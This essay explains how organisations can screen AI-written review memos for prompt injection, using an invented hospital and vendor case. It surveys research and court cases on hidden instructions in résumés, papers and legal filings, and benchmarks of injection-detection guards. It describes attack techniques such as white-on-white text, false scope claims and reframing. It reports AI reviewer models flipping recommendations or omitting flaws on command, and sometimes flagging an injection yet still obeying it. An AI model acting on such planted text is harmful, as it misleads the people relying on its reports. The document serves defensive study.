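# Screening AI-written review memos before a human approver reads them

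## How a submitted document becomes a memo and then a decision

Screening a review memo means checking an AI-written assessment of a document before the person deciding on the document reads it. An organisation first receives a submission, such as a research paper, a contract, a job application or a supplier's security file. A language model, a program that reads and generates text, then writes a memo assessing the submission. A person reads the memo and accepts the submission, refuses it or sends it back. This saves that person hours of reading but leaves them dependent on a memo that nobody in the organisation wrote.

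Submitters usually want a particular answer. A submitter who knows or guesses that a model will read the submission can add text that skews the assessment. The obvious defence is to check the submission before the model reads it. Checking the finished memo as well is extra work, so it is justified only if it catches something the first check misses.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy software, and the vendor sends in a 40-page security file. This file is the *source document*, the submission the model reviews, written by someone with an interest in the outcome. Page 31 lists two critical, unfixed flaws that date from before March. On another page, the vendor declares all findings from before March superseded and outside the review. The hospital's *reviewer model*, the language model that reads the file and writes the assessment, produces a *review memo* that recommends approval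 and mentions neither flaw. The *approver*, the hospital employee who reads the memo and decides, has no particular reason to open page 31.

The vendor's remark about March is a *scope claim*, a statement in the source document that wrongly declares some matter settled, superseded or outside the review. It is wrong because the flaws are still there and because the hospital decides what its own review covers. The result is a *manipulated memo*, meaning that illegitimate influence, rather than the merits of the submission, changed its findings, omissions or recommendation.

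### The path from file to decision

At the start, the vendor controls everything in the document, including its formatting and any hidden content. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dishonest job applicant who can set the position, font, colour and layering of every piece of text in a PDF. The applicant needs only to suspect that the employer has a screening system, not to know how it works. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), an article for solicitors, adds document metadata, images and invisible characters as other places to hide instructions.

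Software then extracts the text. A person sees the displayed or printed page, but the model often works from the characters that a parser pulls out of the file. These can include text the person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. The hospital chooses the parser, but the extracted text still comes from the vendor. Extraction can also rearrange the text. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI hiring tools, many hiring pipelines sort a résumé into fixed fields before scoring it. That can make a fabricated qualification a more reliable attack than a hidden command, presumably because the qualification lands in a field that counts towards the score.

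The *input screen* then checks the source document before the reviewer model reads it. The hospital or its software supplier sets the rules. The screen may block the file, remove a suspicious passage or raise a warning. Any text that passes reaches the reviewer model in the vendor's own words. A screen that looks for hidden text will miss the sentence about March, because that sentence is visible, grammatical and unremarkable in a security file.

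The reviewer model's step is the first to combine text from the hospital and the vendor. Hospital staff have written instructions to summarise the file, list the open flaws and recommend a decision. The pipeline joins those instructions to the vendor's 40 pages and sends them to the model as one input.

Nobody directly controls the memo's wording. The hospital influences it through the instructions and the vendor influences it through the file, but the memo arrives in the hospital's template and reads like a colleague's work. The vendor's scope claim can cause the memo to omit an issue without the claim itself appearing there. An approver who would have objected to a vendor telling the hospital what to ignore then has no chance to object, because the memo doesn't show that the vendor did so.

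The *output screen* checks the memo after the model writes it and before the approver sees it. At this stage, the hospital is back in control. The screen may read the memo alone or with the source document. This choice matters a lot for catching omissions, because the flaws missing from the memo appear only on page 31 of the source.

The hospital or its software supplier also decides how to display the memo, a step that is easy to overlook. This includes whether the recommendation sits at the top in green, whether each finding links to a page of the file, and where a warning from either screening check appears. These choices determine how much of the vendor's original text the approver sees.

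The last step is the *approval gate*, where nothing proceeds until the approver decides. The approver has full control over the decision but little over the information behind it. Smith advises solicitors never to rely on an AI summary of someone else's material without checking the underlying documents. This is a sound rule for a contested lawsuit, but applied strictly at the hospital, it would send the approver back to all 40 pages, and the memo would save very little work.

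### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

*Prompt injection* is text in the material being processed that the model treats as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model's input, the prompt, typically combines an instruction for a task with the data for that task. Prompt injection is possible because the model turns both into one sequence of word fragments and generates its answer from the whole sequence.

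A database can accept a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so that nothing in the name field ever runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. Developers mark which text in the prompt came from the operator and which came from an uploaded file, and they train models to give the operator's words priority. But the marks are part of the same input, and training makes a model likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will. Unusual phrasing in the file may still lead the model to follow the file over the operator.

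Lawyers give much the same description. *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who had warned roughly a year earlier that a summarising tool reads the full text layer of a brief, including text the eye misses. He wrote that unless somebody constrains the tool, it may fail to distinguish a court's standing order from directions that a bad actor has hidden in a filing. Smith asked providers of legal AI tools about this. They replied that their platforms have safeguards and treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material, but conceded that no system can certify a document free of prompt injection.

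Models often resist planted instructions, but not reliably. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* describes a test in which reporters uploaded a court motion with hidden instructions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT proposed a ruling against the motion and, when asked, identified the hidden text and said it had disregarded it. The test covers one crude attempt on one system. Masnick mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models caught the trick and others did not. How much planted text changes a memo depends heavily on the model and the attack.

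A second difficulty would remain even if a model obeyed only its operator. The reviewer model reads the source document so that its contents can shape the memo. If the vendor had truthfully written that a patch in April closed both flaws, the memo should reflect that. But a true statement about April looks like a false one about March, and neither is phrased as a command. To tell them apart, the model must compare the statement with page 31 and with the hospital's own idea of what the review covers.

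### Attempts in preprints and courts

In 2025 researchers hid instructions in preprints, papers posted publicly before peer review, to manipulate the reviews. The roles match those at the hospital: the author writes the source document, a referee may give it to a model, and an editor decides based on the resulting review. Zhang and colleagues cite this among a small number of real-world incidents and fairly call the reports anecdotal and isolated, since they show that some authors tried it but not how often it happens.

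The court cases are better documented, because judges had to set out what had happened. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for an initial petition that contained white text on a white background, instructing AI systems in a way meant to weaken their scrutiny of the petition. The lawyers represented a machine operator suing a farm for overtime and other pay. The fine was about R$84,200, which was 10% of the value of the claim and half the legal maximum, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA*. The judge thought the instruction could have been used against either the opposing party's software or the court's.

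The court used Galileu, a tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions. According to the court system's account, which appears in translation in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, raised a prominent alert and kept the passage out of further processing. It proposed no penalty, and the judge examined the passage himself before taking any action. The input screen and the human decision thus worked in the intended order, although the account comes from the organisation that built the tool. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the ruling acknowledged no concrete harm to the proceedings. The lawyers dispute the finding of bad faith. In a joint statement in VEJA's *Justiça dos EUA cita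 caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, they say they wanted to protect their client from possible errors by the AI tool and did not want to sway the judge.

Brazil's higher courts soon had similar cases. The Superior Court of Justice opened an inquiry on 20 May 2026, the same week that a group of lawyers from Brasília brought it 11 suspect criminal cases from three states and the Federal District. Its president said the court's generative AI system already had specific commands to stop such tricks, according to *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (GZH, 2026). *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that by November the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. That count includes only filings in which the court noticed something, so it does not give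 a success rate. By then, Supreme Federal Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a defence lawyer R$5,000 for the same practice, according to *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026).

A judge ruled in the Connecticut case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, on 6 August 2026. A plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden tiny white text in a July motion, instructing any AI system to side with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error. A person at the court, rather than software, caught this after noticing that the pages had more white space than his other filings, 404 Media reports. The plaintiff said he was auditing whether the court was using AI, but the judge did not believe him. He kept hiding messages in new filings after the court had warned him, and the judge withdrew his right to file electronically.

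The Connecticut judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. His court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text manipulated no memo. He held that the attempt was still wrong, because the text was aimed at whatever tool any reader might use. Connecticut's court rules require people who use AI to verify its output, a duty that grew out of invented case citations. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge as saying that such a framework does not reach a filer who manipulates the input. That ruling concerns whom the rule binds. It does not settle whether a careful check of the output would have revealed the manipulation, since his court had no output to check.

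### What 196,682 résumés contained

Only the résumé study gives a rate. Zhang and colleagues obtained 196,682 résumés, with identifying details removed, from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the research. One set of 83,277 came from the company's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. The researchers' main detector first applies simple visual rules, for instance flagging letters that are below a minimum size or too close in colour to the background. It then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious passage is a deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second.

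False alarms and missed cases both affect that total. The researchers manually checked part of the first set and estimate that 86.1% of the detector's flags were correct; the false alarms were mostly decorative text, watermark fragments and odd headers. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text. On this basis they call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems a little confident. It is best taken as an order of magnitude, because if the detectors missed hidden text in one résumé out of every hundred, a sample of 100 would still come up clean more than a third of the time, and the true total would be roughly double.

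In 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the first set and 95.7% in the second, the text hidden from recruiters consisted of skills, job titles or invented experience, with no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection and count it as prompt injection, although the definition above requires the model to treat the text as an instruction. These percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or seven in every 10,000, contained explicit commands.

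Some of this predates language models. In the second set, the rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were mostly trying to get past keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect applicants have become more wary of being caught. The estimated number of such résumés in the hireEZ product still kept rising, because applications grew faster than the rate fell.

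The study measured what applicants hid, and its prevalence figures do not show whether this got anyone an interview. Most of these applicants supplied false material for the software to process as usual, rather than giving it instructions. This is still relevant to the hospital because the vendor's sentence about March works the same way. That sentence is in ordinary black type, however, so a rule that checks font size or colour would not catch it.

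## What counts as manipulation of a memo

The hospital's memo recommends approval and leaves out two critical flaws. A careless reviewer model could have written the same memo, word for word, from a file in which the vendor never mentioned March. So the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether somebody manipulated the memo. That depends on what caused the wording, and the usual way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and see what changes.

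A memo counts as manipulated if it would have been different had the source document contained the same facts without the illegitimate text. In the hospital example, the test is to delete the vendor's sentence about March, keep the two flaws on page 31, and rerun the same reviewer model with the same instructions. If the flaws now appear in the memo, the vendor's sentence was suppressing them.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the reviews 12 language models wrote for 898 conference papers, both as submitted and with a hidden instruction added, keeping everything else fixed. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison to train two models. One learns to write stronger injections, while the other learns to give the clean and attacked versions of a paper the same review.

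A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can produce different memos without any interference. A fair comparison therefore needs several memos from each version of the file. Suppose 9 out of 10 memos omit the flaws when the file contains the vendor's sentence, and 3 out of 10 omit them when it doesn't. The sentence has raised the omission rate by 60 percentage points. If a memo written from the file with the sentence omits the flaws, the chance that the sentence caused the omission is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or two in three. This assumes that the sentence never causes the model to include a flaw it would otherwise have missed.

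### Who may influence the review

The vendor can choose how to describe its own product, but the hospital decides how to run its review. Text in the file is illegitimate if it is false or if it is an attempt to take control of the review. The sentence about March is false, and it is also an attempt to take control of the review.

Hidden prompts can be legitimate when the people running the review use them. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, bans referees from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. Its organisers added hidden prompts to papers so that a chatbot would put telltale phrases into its review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Some scientists object that this erodes trust, but organisers, unlike authors, are entitled to set the terms of the review. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection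 Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, notes that some commentators see authors' hidden prompts as self-defence against referees who use chatbots. But an author who hides a prompt demanding a good review is trying to choose the verdict, and a referee's misconduct doesn't entitle the author to do that.

The definition also covers plain lies. A vendor that claims a security certificate it doesn't hold changes the memo, just as the applicants did by hiding invented jobs in their résumés. A human reviewer might have believed the claim too, so this kind of manipulation depends little on the use of a language model.

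### Errors, inventions and advocacy

An honest error is one the reviewer model would have made anyway. Such errors are common enough that a missing finding is weak evidence of manipulation. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) had three models review versions of a urology paper with deliberate scientific flaws. Without any injection, 81.1% of reviews missed at least one flaw. With a hidden instruction to recommend acceptance, 91.5% did. By the calculation used for the hospital, the injection accounts for only about one in nine of the injected-paper reviews that missed a flaw.

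An overly favorable memo is also weak evidence of manipulation. Keuper gave ten models 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference. Of the ratings human referees had given, 43% were on the accepting side of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accepting ratings to 94% of the papers, with nothing planted in them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted contradictions into published AI papers to test whether automated review systems would notice. Although nobody had told the systems to ignore the contradictions, they missed more of those that were less directly related to a paper's main claims.

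Reviewer models also invent facts. A model might write that the vendor holds a certificate that appears nowhere in the file, much as chatbots have given lawyers non-existent court cases. Such a memo is false but not manipulated, because no text in the file led to the error.

Advocacy is harder to separate from manipulation because submitters intend it to change the memo, and it does. It doesn't count as manipulation if the text is legitimate. For example, a vendor may choose which true statements to put first, and may openly ask the hospital to look closely at its encryption, a request the hospital is free to ignore.

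### What the approver might see

Manipulation can take several forms in the finished memo, and one memo can combine them.

| Form | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Changed recommendation | The memo recommends approval where the facts call for sending the file back |
| Omitted finding | Neither flaw on page 31 appears |
| False assertion | The memo states that a patch closed both flaws |
| Borrowed authority | The memo presents the vendor's view of the scope as hospital policy or an auditor's ruling |
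| Slanted emphasis | Encryption gets two pages, the flaws half a sentence |
| Instruction to the approver | The memo tells the approver that the annexes need no checking |
| Hidden or active content | The memo contains a link to a site the vendor controls, or invisible text that another program will read |

Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, produced some of these together in a small test. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, he sent an email about an invoice through a summariser built on Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times clean and ten times with hidden text that claimed official standing. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and a false amount, more than five times the real one. They also left out a real deadline and a real person's name, which every clean summary had included. None mentioned that the email contained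 contradictory information. Gibney acknowledges that he used only one email and one model, with no safeguards. He also set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs are close to one run repeated.

Claims to authority can backfire. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) found that invented endorsements lowered a paper's score by about four points out of 35 with two of the open models tested.

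The last two forms in the table are meant to influence what the approver or the approver's software does next, rather than the recommendation. A memo could report both flaws accurately and recommend refusal but contain a link that the vendor wanted someone to click. The peer-review experiments measured scores, recommendations and the content of the criticism, so they give no rate for either form.

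### Four test cases

If the hospital removes the vendor's scope claim and the reviewer model then lists the two flaws, the original memo counts as manipulated, even though the vendor hid nothing and issued no command. If the model lists the flaws despite the claim, the vendor's attempt failed and the memo is sound. The attempt may still deserve a penalty, as the Connecticut judge decided about hidden text that no AI ever read.

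A vendor could also influence the review without writing anything false or giving the reviewer instructions, for example by stating its product's flaws plainly on page 31, after 30 pages of good news. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much presentation alone can raise an AI reviewer's scores. A program rewrote the framing of research papers, such as abstracts, introductions and discussions, for up to eight rounds, using the AI reviewer's comments to choose the next change. It could not alter experiments, figures or results, or add claims that the original paper didn't support. Across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

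Yang and colleagues call this an attack, but they acknowledge that the edits are visible, fall within normal academic practice and break no conference policy. Under the counterfactual definition, the resulting reviews are not manipulated. They are too generous because the AI reviewer is a poor judge, so the hospital would need a better reviewer model and would have no grounds to accuse the vendor. The AI reviewers could also mistake a limitation that only appears to be addressed for one that has been resolved, which is closer to manipulation. If a vendor words its discussion of a flaw to imply that the flaw is fixed, the text is false, and a memo that repeats it is manipulated.

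The definition has a gap when a memo quotes an injection in order to report it. Suppose the hospital's memo lists both flaws and warns the approver that the vendor tried to exclude them. The warning wouldn't be there without the vendor's sentence, so under a literal reading of the definition, the most useful memo the hospital could get would count as manipulated. We can fix this by treating the vendor's attempt as one of the facts. A passage that attributes the planted text to the vendor, and doesn't act on it, then counts as a true finding about the file.

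When a memo reports an injection, the rest of it still needs judging, because a model can report an injection and follow it anyway. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) told four models to ignore any recommendation inside a medical manuscript and mention any they found. DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but reversed its original recommendation in 99.4%. Claude Opus 4 reported it in 98.8% and still reversed its recommendation in 38.9%. At least some of these reviews must have contained both the warning and the result the planted text asked for. An approver who saw the warning might well make the mistake of trusting the recommendation more.

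The last case is a manipulated memo with the right verdict. Perhaps the hospital would have bought the software anyway, because it will run on a machine with no network connection. The memo recommends approval with or without the vendor's sentence in the file, but it lists the flaws only when the sentence is absent. Because the sentence changes the findings, the memo counts as manipulated. The approver may lose, for example, the chance to require a patch before signing. A study that counted only wrong verdicts would miss this case. In Keuper's test, Mistral Medium rated 99% of papers acceptable without any injection, so planted praise could change almost no verdicts, whatever its effect on the reasons.

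### How far planted text moves a review

Nearly all the measurements come from peer review, because researchers can get thousands of papers with human reviews to compare against. The figures for contracts and vendor files might be quite different.

Keuper had models review each paper three times, with no added text, with a short text asking for high scores, and with one asking for low scores. GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 100% with the favourable text and fell to zero with the hostile one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate started at 94% and also went to 100% and zero. The rates of three open models, from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, hardly changed with either text. That isn't a reason to prefer them, because 56% to 70% of their reviews gave ratings that don't exist on the ICLR form. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

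The most dramatic result came from the urology study, in which Choi and colleagues made four versions of one paper, one sound and three flawed, and ran each combination of version, model and instructions 30 times. Under neutral instructions, hidden text raised the acceptance rate from zero to nearly 100% for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Gemini's average score doubled, from 2.5 to the maximum of 5. Under strict instructions, Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. GPT-4o mini almost never did, but it recommended only minor revisions for every manuscript and gave higher scores. The 30 repetitions show that the effect on this paper wasn't due to chance, but the study tested only one paper, so the results may not apply to others.

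Tomazini and colleagues used 180 cardiology and critical-care manuscripts, half preprints and half published articles. They recorded each model's recommendation, then planted hidden instructions to give the opposite one. The recommendation flipped in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%), ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. When they warned the models to ignore such text, the recommendation still flipped in 76.8% of cases, and they concluded that warnings do not meaningfully help.

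That conclusion needs a closer look because the models had initially accepted most manuscripts, so the planted text asked for rejection in 643 of the 720 cases, the opposite of what a vendor or an author wants. In the other 77 cases it asked for acceptance, and it succeeded in 58 of them without the warning and 31 with it. The warning seems to have cut the success rate from 75% to 40% for the kind of manipulation that matters at an approval gate. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't run each clean manuscript twice, so some of those rejections might have changed to acceptances on a second run even without the planted text.

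Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 experiments with ChatGPT and Gemini on NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates measure compliance, and a model can comply with a request for praise on a paper it would have praised anyway, so the share of reviews that changed for the worse may be lower.

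Li and colleagues avoid that problem by looking only at papers that the model scored below 8 out of 10 in the clean run. The table gives the share of those papers, from three conferences, whose score rose after the researchers added one hidden instruction.

| Model | Released | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
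| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

Small score increases matter less than increases to 8, which the study treats as an acceptance-level score. GPT-5.4 raised fewer than 5% of its low-scoring papers to that level at each of the three conferences, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised 63% to 71%.

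Li and colleagues also report that injections soften the criticism in a review, even when the score stays the same. The number of negative remarks fell in about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews. This is much less convincing than the evidence from scores, because the number of negative remarks could easily go up or down between any two runs. It also fell less often for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-5.4 (21.1% against 33.3% of ICLR 2023 reviews), although GPT-4o mini's scores rose far more often. If the injections were softening the criticism, one would expect negative remarks to fall more often for GPT-4o mini. The drop in flaws found in the urology study is better evidence that planted text affects the substance of a review.

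### Why the figures disagree

Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out almost a year after Gemini 2.5 Flash and was swayed about as much. Resistance differs much more between makers than between one maker's recent models, which suggests that it depends on how a company trains its models to treat text inside documents. Size may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Sahoo and colleagues found that GPT-5 was barely swayed while GPT-5-mini was more vulnerable, but in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini was nearly as steady as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's steadiness also counts against Keuper's suspicion that following instructions well makes a model more vulnerable, since a model can learn whose instructions to follow.

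Differences in set-up explain some of the remaining variation. GPT-5-mini accepted every paper after Keuper's favourable text, but Li and colleagues raised its score on no more than a fifth of low-scoring papers. Keuper put the planted text in the prompt directly before the paper, where a user's own request would normally go, while Li and colleagues put theirs inside the paper. A model that gives priority to its user could reasonably treat the two differently. The wording of the injection also matters. When Li and colleagues varied it for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest version almost entirely determined the outcome, and weaker versions had much less effect.

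GPT-4o mini raised its score on 91.9% of low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. The difference has no obvious explanation, since the rating scale and the planted instruction were the same. A success rate from one set of documents is therefore a poor guide to another, even for the same model. Generous starting scores can also make a success rate misleading. Llama 3.3 70B raised its score on every low-scoring paper from the two older conferences, but its initial scores were so generous that there were only about 30 such papers.

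Most of these models are now out of date. The three in the urology study are among the older ones, so the jump from zero to nearly 100% is not a reliable forecast for a current system. Keuper tested versions from 2025 or earlier, as did Tomazini and colleagues, and the makers have since replaced them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are the closest to current products, although both companies have since released stronger models. The problem has persisted through several generations of models, however. Teo and colleagues, publishing in October 2026, still found automated review systems vulnerable to manipulation.

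The larger gap for the hospital is that nearly all these experiments planted an explicit request for a particular verdict, while the vendor's sentence about March contains no request. GPT-5-mini mostly resisted the hidden instruction that Li and colleagues planted, but Yang and colleagues raised its scores, and those of two other models, with visible changes of framing.

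## What checks on the document miss

An input screen gives the hospital a chance to stop the vendor's sentence about March before the reviewer model reads it. Most tools for this are *guards*, small language models trained to tell prompt injections from ordinary text. A guard is cheap enough to run on every file, but it usually reads only about a page at a time. The screen therefore has to split long files, which causes many of its mistakes.

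### How an input screen reads a long file

The screen splits the extracted text into *windows*, typically of 512 tokens (word fragments), or a little under 400 words. The hospital's 40-page file comes to about 50 windows. The guard gives each window a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like an injection. The screen flags the whole file if any window scores above a *threshold*, often the maker's default of 0.5.

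Flagging on a single window makes sense, because the vendor's sentence fills one line of one window and an average over all 50 would bury it. The drawback is that a clean file gets 50 chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly flags a share p of clean windows, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The probability that it flags a clean file of N windows is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

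A guard that wrongly flags 1% of clean windows would flag 12% of clean files with 13 windows, and about 40% of clean files as long as the hospital's. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which gives the formula for these rates, uses the example of a 2,000-word document cut into 402 small windows, which would be flagged 98% of the time even if it were clean. To flag only 1% of clean 50-window files, the guard could wrongly flag only about one clean window in 5,000.

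The formula is only a rough guide because pages of the same file resemble each other, so real windows aren't independent. Developers can also choose the threshold with whole documents in mind. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a detector for web pages that takes the highest score from overlapping 512-token windows. Its developers trained it on pairs of pages, one attacked and one not, and fixed a strict threshold before testing. It wrongly flagged between 0.83% and 1.24% of clean pages, depending on the page format. A detector can therefore check long documents without constant false alarms, but the hospital would need a stock of its own clean security files to set the threshold.

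Length also causes misses. A guard scores each window as a whole, so a 30-word instruction surrounded by 350 words of ordinary text may score much lower than it would alone. Smaller windows reduce this *dilution*, but a file then has more windows that could each trigger a false alarm. Halving the window size would give the hospital's file 100 windows. At a 1% error rate per window, the probability of at least one false alarm would rise from 40% to 63%.

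*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on long papers, résumés, emails and code reviews, with 100 synthetic documents of each type. The planted text falsely claimed to come from someone in authority. Most detectors flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. Among the more balanced ones, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged 4% of clean papers but missed 62% of attacked ones. PIShield flagged no clean documents but missed 34% of attacked papers, 45% of attacked résumés and 85% of attacked emails. Dilution may explain some of these misses, but the researchers didn't separate it from other causes, such as where the planted text sits in the document.

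### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

The closest evidence to the hospital's situation comes from contracts, which are also long documents written by a party with an interest in the review. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven freely available guards on two collections. One contains 683 confidential contracts from a commercial contract-review service. The other, CUAD, contains 510 public contracts that companies filed with the US securities regulator. Half the contracts in each collection have 13 windows or fewer, but the longest has 358.

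The researchers ran the guards on the untouched contracts and counted every flag as a false alarm. They then took 60 contracts from each collection and inserted one passage at a time from a set of fourteen. Nine passages were meant to direct the review, some written as blunt commands and others in the style of a contract clause. Three were scope claims. The other two were harmless controls: an ordinary clause about notices and a request that any AI reviewer state the contract's effective date.

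A guard's score often depended more on the contract than on the inserted passage. With ProtectAI v2, the choice of contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in scores on the confidential set. The usual measure of a detector, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a random attacked document scores higher than a random clean one, and differences between contracts would distort it here. Heimann and colleagues therefore used *paired AUC*, which compares each attacked contract with its own original:

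paired AUC = (pairs where the attacked version scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the attack always raised the score, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A guard could get a high value by reacting to any insertion, so the researchers made the same calculation for the harmless passages. A good guard would have a value near 1 for the attacks and near 0.5 for the harmless passages. Each cell in the table lists the confidential set first and the public set second.

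| Screen | Clean contracts flagged | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% / 11.8% | 0.898 / 0.888 | 0.833 / 0.729 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% / 12.0% | 0.700 / 0.795 | 0.533 / 0.546 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.0% / 0.2% | 0.729 / 0.656 | 0.625 / 0.525 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% / 0% | 0.513 / 0.493 | 0.550 / 0.504 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% / 6.1% | 0.702 / 0.652 | 0.546 / 0.475 |
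| Wolf Defender | 5.0% / 4.1% | 0.648 / 0.682 | 0.442 / 0.458 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% / 78.0% | 0.476 / 0.646 | 0.442 / 0.567 |
| deepset | 91.4% / 100% | 0.828 / 0.588 | 0.717 / 0.567 |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% / 100% | 0.681 / 0.563 | 0.354 / 0.463 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% / 2.4% | 0.504 / 0.506 | 0.500 / 0.479 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% / 42.5% | 0.369 / 0.519 | 0.358 / 0.500 |
| Five text patterns | 0.3% / 0% | – | – |
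| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.982 / 0.969 | 0.696 / 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% / 0% | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.642 / 0.692 |

DistilBERT flagged 92.39% of the confidential contracts, and both DistilBERT and deepset flagged every public one. Both guards also flagged almost any piece of contract text longer than about two dozen tokens, so document length doesn't explain these results. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but its paired AUC shows that it could barely distinguish an attacked contract from the original. Horizon Labs, a guard trained on injections in documents, had the highest paired AUC of the eleven, but on the confidential set it reacted almost as strongly to the harmless passages as to the injections.

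The "five text patterns" are regular expressions that search for stock phrases from known injections. They caught 22.2% of the attacks (two of the nine passages) with almost no false alarms. No guard beat them on catches or false alarms without doing worse on the other. Horizon Labs caught 38.0% of attacks on the confidential set when its threshold was adjusted to allow 1% false alarms, and some organisations might accept that trade. At its default threshold, however, it flagged more than one clean contract in nine. Heimann and colleagues conclude that no guard is usable for this job, which seems fair for a guard that has to work on its own and without adjustment.

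They also tested dilution by scoring each passage alone and then inside contracts that the guard had passed as clean. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four blunt commands alone, but only 2% of the contracts containing those three. Horizon Labs flagged all four alone and 99% of the contracts containing them, even though its windows are four times as long. Dilution is evidently a weakness of particular guards, not an unavoidable result of reading long documents.

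The results also depended on what the reviewer was looking for, so a guard that does well on one part of a review may do badly on another. The main test concerned service-level commitments, such as guaranteed uptime. When the researchers adapted the same passages to a question about confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the confidential set rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

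An input screen can miss planted text because the wording is unfamiliar, because the text contains no instruction, or because the text never reaches the screen. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, better training may help the screen catch unfamiliar wording, but it can't help if the screen never receives the text.

### Instructions in unfamiliar wording

Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences to find out what the guards respond to, varying the purpose of an instruction separately from its phrasing. Some sentences asked for something harmful, such as leaving out a finding, and others for something harmless. Wolf Defender's flag rate was 27.9 percentage points higher for the harmful sentences than for the harmless ones, the widest gap of any guard. Horizon Labs flagged the harmless ones slightly more often.

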